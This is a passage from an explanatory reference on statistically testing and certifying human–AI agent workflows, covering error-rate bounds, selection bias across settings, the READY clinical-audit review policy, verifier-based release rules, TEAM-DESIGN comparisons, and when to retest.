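The smallest test is often a poor choice. As the last column shows, a workflow that errs in only 1% of cases would fail the 59-case test almost half the time.

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 59 cases, sees one error and then adds 34 more to reach 93 has given the workflow two chances to pass. If its true error rate is exactly 5 percent, it passes with a probability of about 7.5 percent instead of 5. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a regulator fix the acceptable failure rate publicly and in advance, and certify a system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate does not exceed that rate. Everyone can then calculate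 how many cases the test will need.

### Why the best of many settings looks too good

An agent workflow has many possible settings, such as how confident the agent must be before its answer goes out unreviewed. Suppose a company tries 20 settings, each on a different set of 59 cases, and keeps one that made no errors. If every setting really has a 5 percent error rate, each has about a 5 percent chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is 63 percent. If the company tries all the settings on the same 59 cases, their results will be similar and this chance will be lower, but usually still well above 5 percent.

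One remedy is to choose the setting on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on new cases. The frozen setting then needs only the usual 59 clean cases. The other is to test all the settings on the same data but require more evidence for each. Dividing the 5 percent risk among 20 settings leaves 0.25 percent for each, so each needs 117 clean cases.

Neither remedy proves that the chosen setting is the best, which would take far more data. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines an agent's choice of action after a failure. When the best action was only 6 percentage points ahead, 512 runs per action were almost never enough to prove which action was best. But a company that has a limit only needs a setting that meets it.

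### READY: choose a review policy, then test it on new cases

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) takes the first approach. Its test case is the clinical audit, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", with a confidence level. The answer stands if the confidence reaches an operating threshold, and otherwise a clinician reviews it.

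Let c be the share of answers that stand without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The reliability of the whole workflow is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The researchers ran 16 agent systems once on each of 750 cases and saved their answers and stated confidence. Because the decision to send a case for review comes after the agent has finished, they could test every confidence threshold on the saved runs. For each system, they used 375 cases to find the threshold that reached the target reliability plus a margin of 5 percentage points with the least review. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. The review policy qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability met the target, which was 76 percent in the main comparison.

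| | Agent alone | Cases sent to review | Workflow's reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

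Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 audits would need about 99 hours of review with Sonnet 5 and 131 with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values across all its cases, which left few possible thresholds, and none met the requirement without sending every case to review.

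GLM-5.2's estimated reliability of just above 76 percent met the target, but the lower bound was well below it, so the test did not prove that the workflow was reliable enough. Better reviewers could not have changed that result, because they would have seen only 10.9 percent of the cases. Even if they had made no mistakes, the lower bound would have risen only to about 73.6 percent.

Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95 percent of the policies qualified with the 5-point margin and 46 percent without it. A threshold that barely reaches the target on the first 375 cases has often done so partly by luck, and the test on new cases requires the lower bound, not just the estimate, to be above the target.

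The guarantee covers one system and one target at a time. A company that looked at the results for all 16 systems and bought the one that needed the least review would again be using the test data to make its choice. It could avoid this by using the first 375 cases to pick the system.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 percent of reviewed cases would end up correct, and present every result as conditional on that assumption. In this reference's terms, they ran a model-only test and calculated the workflow's result. When they lowered the assumption to 80 percent, 311 of the 496 policies required review of every case.

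On the same assumption, clinicians who reviewed everything would be right 90 percent of the time, more often than any of the workflows that save review time. Sonnet 5's workflow would save about 235 hours per 1,000 audits but produce about 44 more wrong answers than full review, or about one for every five hours saved. Qualifying at the 76 percent target does not show whether the time saved justifies the extra errors. The target is also barely above what the best agents achieved alone.

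The amount of review also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In 21.9 percent of runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while still reaching the right verdict. Counting those runs as failures raised the average share of cases sent to review from 53 to 70 percent.

### A release rule with two error limits

Rather than hold back cases, Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, correct for having tried many settings. In their workflow, one AI model writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to ten times. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score, and if none does within the allowed attempts, a human expert takes over.

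The company sets two limits. Alpha is the highest acceptable share of released answers that are wrong. Delta is the highest acceptable chance that the pilot leads the company to adopt a rule that exceeds alpha. With alpha at 5 percent and delta at 10 percent, at most one pilot in ten would lead the company to adopt a rule whose released answers are wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

More attempts do not necessarily improve the released answers. On a set of difficult questions with a minimum score of 0.90, 13 percent of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25 percent of those that passed on a later attempt. After several failures, a wrong answer may eventually pass the verifier. The company therefore has to test each combination of minimum score and number of attempts allowed.

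In the pilot, the company randomly assigns each task a minimum score of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, so staff can't give the easy tasks the lowest minimum. The workflow runs until an answer passes or the attempts run out, and an expert grades any answer that passes. If an answer passes on the third attempt, its grade counts for every rule with the same minimum score that allows at least three attempts. The grade doesn't count for rules with other minimum scores, because the workflow might have released a different answer under them.

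Three scores and ten attempt limits give 30 rules. For each rule, the company counts the answers that would have gone out, R, and how many of those were wrong, B. It then calculates the probability of B or fewer errors in R answers if the true error rate were exactly alpha, here 5 percent. A smaller probability is stronger evidence that the rule is safe.

The company then ranks the rules, roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest, and approves them in order until one fails a cutoff that accounts for how many are left (a weighted version of Holm's method). A rule that allows all ten attempts always passes if its probability is at most 1.1 percent, which requires 88 clean answers. If the company were testing only that rule, 45 would be enough. The company adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, every task goes to an expert.

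Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, keeping 1,000 for a final check. With 1,000 graded answers, the workflow released answers to an average of 2.5 percent of the final-check questions without review. With 5,000, it released 24.2 percent, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

The researchers repeated each pilot 30 times, and the average doesn't show how the individual runs turned out. With 1,000 grades, 27 of the 30 runs ended with nothing approved, and the other three resulted in a rule using the strictest score, 1.00, with ten attempts. With 5,000 grades, 29 of the 30 runs resulted in that same rule, which released a quarter of the final questions. The extra grading made the company more likely to have enough evidence to use this rule, but it did not produce a better one.

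Most of the grades were for answers released at the two lower scores, which answers reach far more often. At most about one in eight could have been for answers that reached 1.00. If the company had planned from the start to test only the strictest score with ten attempts, 132 grades with no more than three errors would have been enough, and a rule with a 1.2 percent error rate would pass that test about nine times in ten. The company would have needed earlier evidence to know which rule to pick.

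The difference affects whether the pilot is worth running. If grading an answer takes as long as answering the question, the workflow must handle about 20,000 questions to recover the time spent on 5,000 grades, compared with about 530 questions for 132 grades.

Cho and Sun also prove that no method can replace expert grading with more AI runs, because the number of grades needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In simulations with a 10 percent limit, a workflow with a true error rate of 5 percent needed 600 grades to reach its automation target reliably, and one with a rate of 9 percent needed 16,300.

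Cho and Sun also show that a verifier's repeated approval is a poor substitute. They tested a rule that released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95. It automated 77 percent of the final questions, with an error rate of 5.7 percent, which they count as a violation of the 5 percent limit. With 769 released answers, the true rate could still be slightly below 5 percent, but nobody could have shown that from these results.

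### TEAM-DESIGN: is the workflow better than either one alone?

A workflow can meet an error limit and still be worse than the person alone or the agent alone. The Dane County trial compared all three for bail decisions. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) ask how to make that comparison cheaply once a workflow is in use. A company using the workflow can see how it did on each task, but not how the person or the agent would have done alone. To find out, the company has to pay someone to redo the task without the agent, or run the agent again without the person.

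Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, starts with a small pilot in which the company handles every task all three ways. It uses the results to predict how the person alone and the agent alone would do on later tasks. For each later task, it randomly decides whether to redo the task with the person alone, and separately whether to redo it with the agent alone. The probability is higher where the outcome is hard to predict and lower where redoing the task is expensive. In simplified form, it is proportional to

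√(s / c) / d,

where s is the expected squared error of the prediction, c is the cost of redoing the task, and d is how far the workflow seems to be ahead of the person or agent it is being compared with. If redoing a task costs four times as much, the company does so half as often. A further weight moves money toward whichever comparison needs more evidence.

Because the company chooses at random which tasks to redo, it can correct the predictions. Suppose the workflow succeeds on five similar tasks, scoring 1 each time, and the predicted score for the person alone is 0.7. The apparent gain is 0.3 per task. Each task has a 20 percent chance of being redone by the person alone. Suppose one of the five is redone and the person succeeds, so the prediction was 0.3 too low. Because the chance of a redo was one in five, the company multiplies this error by five and subtracts 1.5 from that task's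 gain, which becomes −1.2. The average gain over the five tasks is now zero, which is correct if the person would have succeeded on all five. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The company keeps the workflow only if the lower confidence bounds on both gains are above zero. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests because the workflow must pass both. If it is no better than the agent alone, it has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing that comparison, whatever happens in the other. Choosing the best of 20 settings does need a correction, because any one of them could score well by chance.

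In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, TEAM-DESIGN correctly found that the workflow beat both alternatives 77 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a standard method that does not account for how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than the standard method, at 39 percent compared with 44 percent.

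Khosravi and Huo also reanalyzed two sets of experiments in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. They scored each judgment as 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability. A clinician who gives an 80 percent chance of melanoma scores 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not. In the melanoma data, clinicians with AI support scored 0.084 higher than unassisted clinicians but 0.021 lower than the model alone. The 0.021 shortfall is only about twice its standard error, so it could be close to zero.

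In all six clinical settings, four of which involved chest X-rays, clinicians assisted by the model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. The gain over unassisted clinicians was statistically significant in four of the six settings, so comparing only clinicians with and without AI would have made the assistance look successful. By contrast, on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people and the agent together solved 31 percent of the tasks, compared with 19 percent for people alone and under 1 percent for the agent alone.

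Requiring a workflow to beat both the model alone and people alone is a demanding rule, and it is sometimes inappropriate. A hospital may not be allowed to let a model decide alone, or may want a doctor to answer for the decision. TEAM-DESIGN lets a company require a minimum gain, but not accept a small loss in exchange for less work. The Swedish screening trial allowed for such a loss with its 20 percent margin. Sonnet 5's audit workflow would fail the rule if clinicians alone were right 90 percent of the time, even though it saves 70 percent of their reviews.

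### An older pattern

The clinical results fit a pattern that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

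When people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment that used the same design for different tasks, people alone were 55 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. At classifying birds, the corresponding figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

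The pattern may not be fixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall loss or gain against the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the same research and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned the correct answers. But an October 2026 update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) again found a gain over people alone (0.53) and a loss against the better of the two (0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few studies tested the AI alone.

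In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. READY and the release rule divide the cases, so a person never sees many of them. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, but did not establish that the division caused the improvement. This finding justifies testing such workflows, but not assuming that they avoid the older problem.

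### What the guarantees take for granted

All the sample sizes above assume that the test cases are a random sample of the work the system will do later. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of routine cases and 10 percent of difficult ones. If one case in ten is difficult, the agent's overall error rate is 1.9 percent. If customers later start sending as many difficult cases as routine ones, the rate rises to 5.5 percent even though the agent has not changed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates for agents depend on assumptions like this one, which audits do not test. The cases must also be independent, so running an agent six times on each of ten tasks does not give 60 independent cases.

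The expert grades also have to be right. If graders notice only half of the errors, a workflow with a 5 percent error rate appears to have a 2.5 percent error rate, and the tester needs 119 clean cases instead of 59. A second expert could estimate how many errors the first expert misses by grading a sample without seeing the first expert's grades.

In their own study, Cho and Sun used the benchmark's answers instead of an expert panel, corrected the grading with AI assistance and a researcher's checks, and dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not determine. A company cannot drop its unclear questions so easily. If the workflow had released answers to a quarter of the dropped questions, as it did for the others, and all those answers had been wrong, the error rate among released answers would have risen from 1.2 to about 5.4 percent, above the limit.

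The reviewers also have to stay attentive. For the Sonnet 5 policy to qualify, at least 68 percent of the cases that clinicians review must end up correct. These are the cases the agent was least confident about, so they are probably harder than average. If tired reviewers approved whatever the agent had written, the workflow would be only as accurate as the agent alone, which was about 75 percent accurate on the second half of the cases, just below the target.

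The company can measure this with hidden cases whose answers are known, as with the officers who check face matches. If the reviewers get 80 of 100 right, the lower 95 percent bound is about 72 percent. That is enough for the Sonnet 5 policy but not for the GPT-5.6 Luna policy, which needs 89 percent. The company should repeat the check after some months, since reviewers' habits may change.

### When to test again

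Cho and Sun's guarantee requires both AI models, and the way they work together, to stay the same from the pilot onward. A company that rents its models may not control when the supplier updates them, so it should ask for a fixed version and treat the workflow as a new system if either model changes. Even a more accurate first model needs a new test, because the verifier may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

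Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. If only the target, the cost of review or the assumed skill of the reviewers changes, the company can recalculate from its saved runs. If the definition of a correct answer changes, it can regrade those runs, provided they contain everything the new definition requires. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, it must rerun the agent. A change in the reviewers' workload or instructions would require retesting the reviewers, but the agent's saved runs would remain valid.

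If the company changes the review policy after seeing the test results, it needs new cases to test the change. It also eventually needs new cases if it keeps updating the system. If it tests every new version on the same held-out cases and adopts the ones that pass, it is gradually using the test data to choose again, and the developers may start fixing the particular cases that failed.

Chatrath and colleagues do not specify how to monitor a workflow between tests. One simple method is to grade ten randomly chosen released answers a day, or about 59 every six days, and run a full test whenever three or more of the 59 are wrong. If an unannounced update raised the error rate from 1.2 to 10 percent, this method would trigger a full test within six days about 94 percent of the time. If the error rate stayed at 1.2 percent, it would cause a false alarm in about 3 percent of six-day periods,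 or roughly twice a year.
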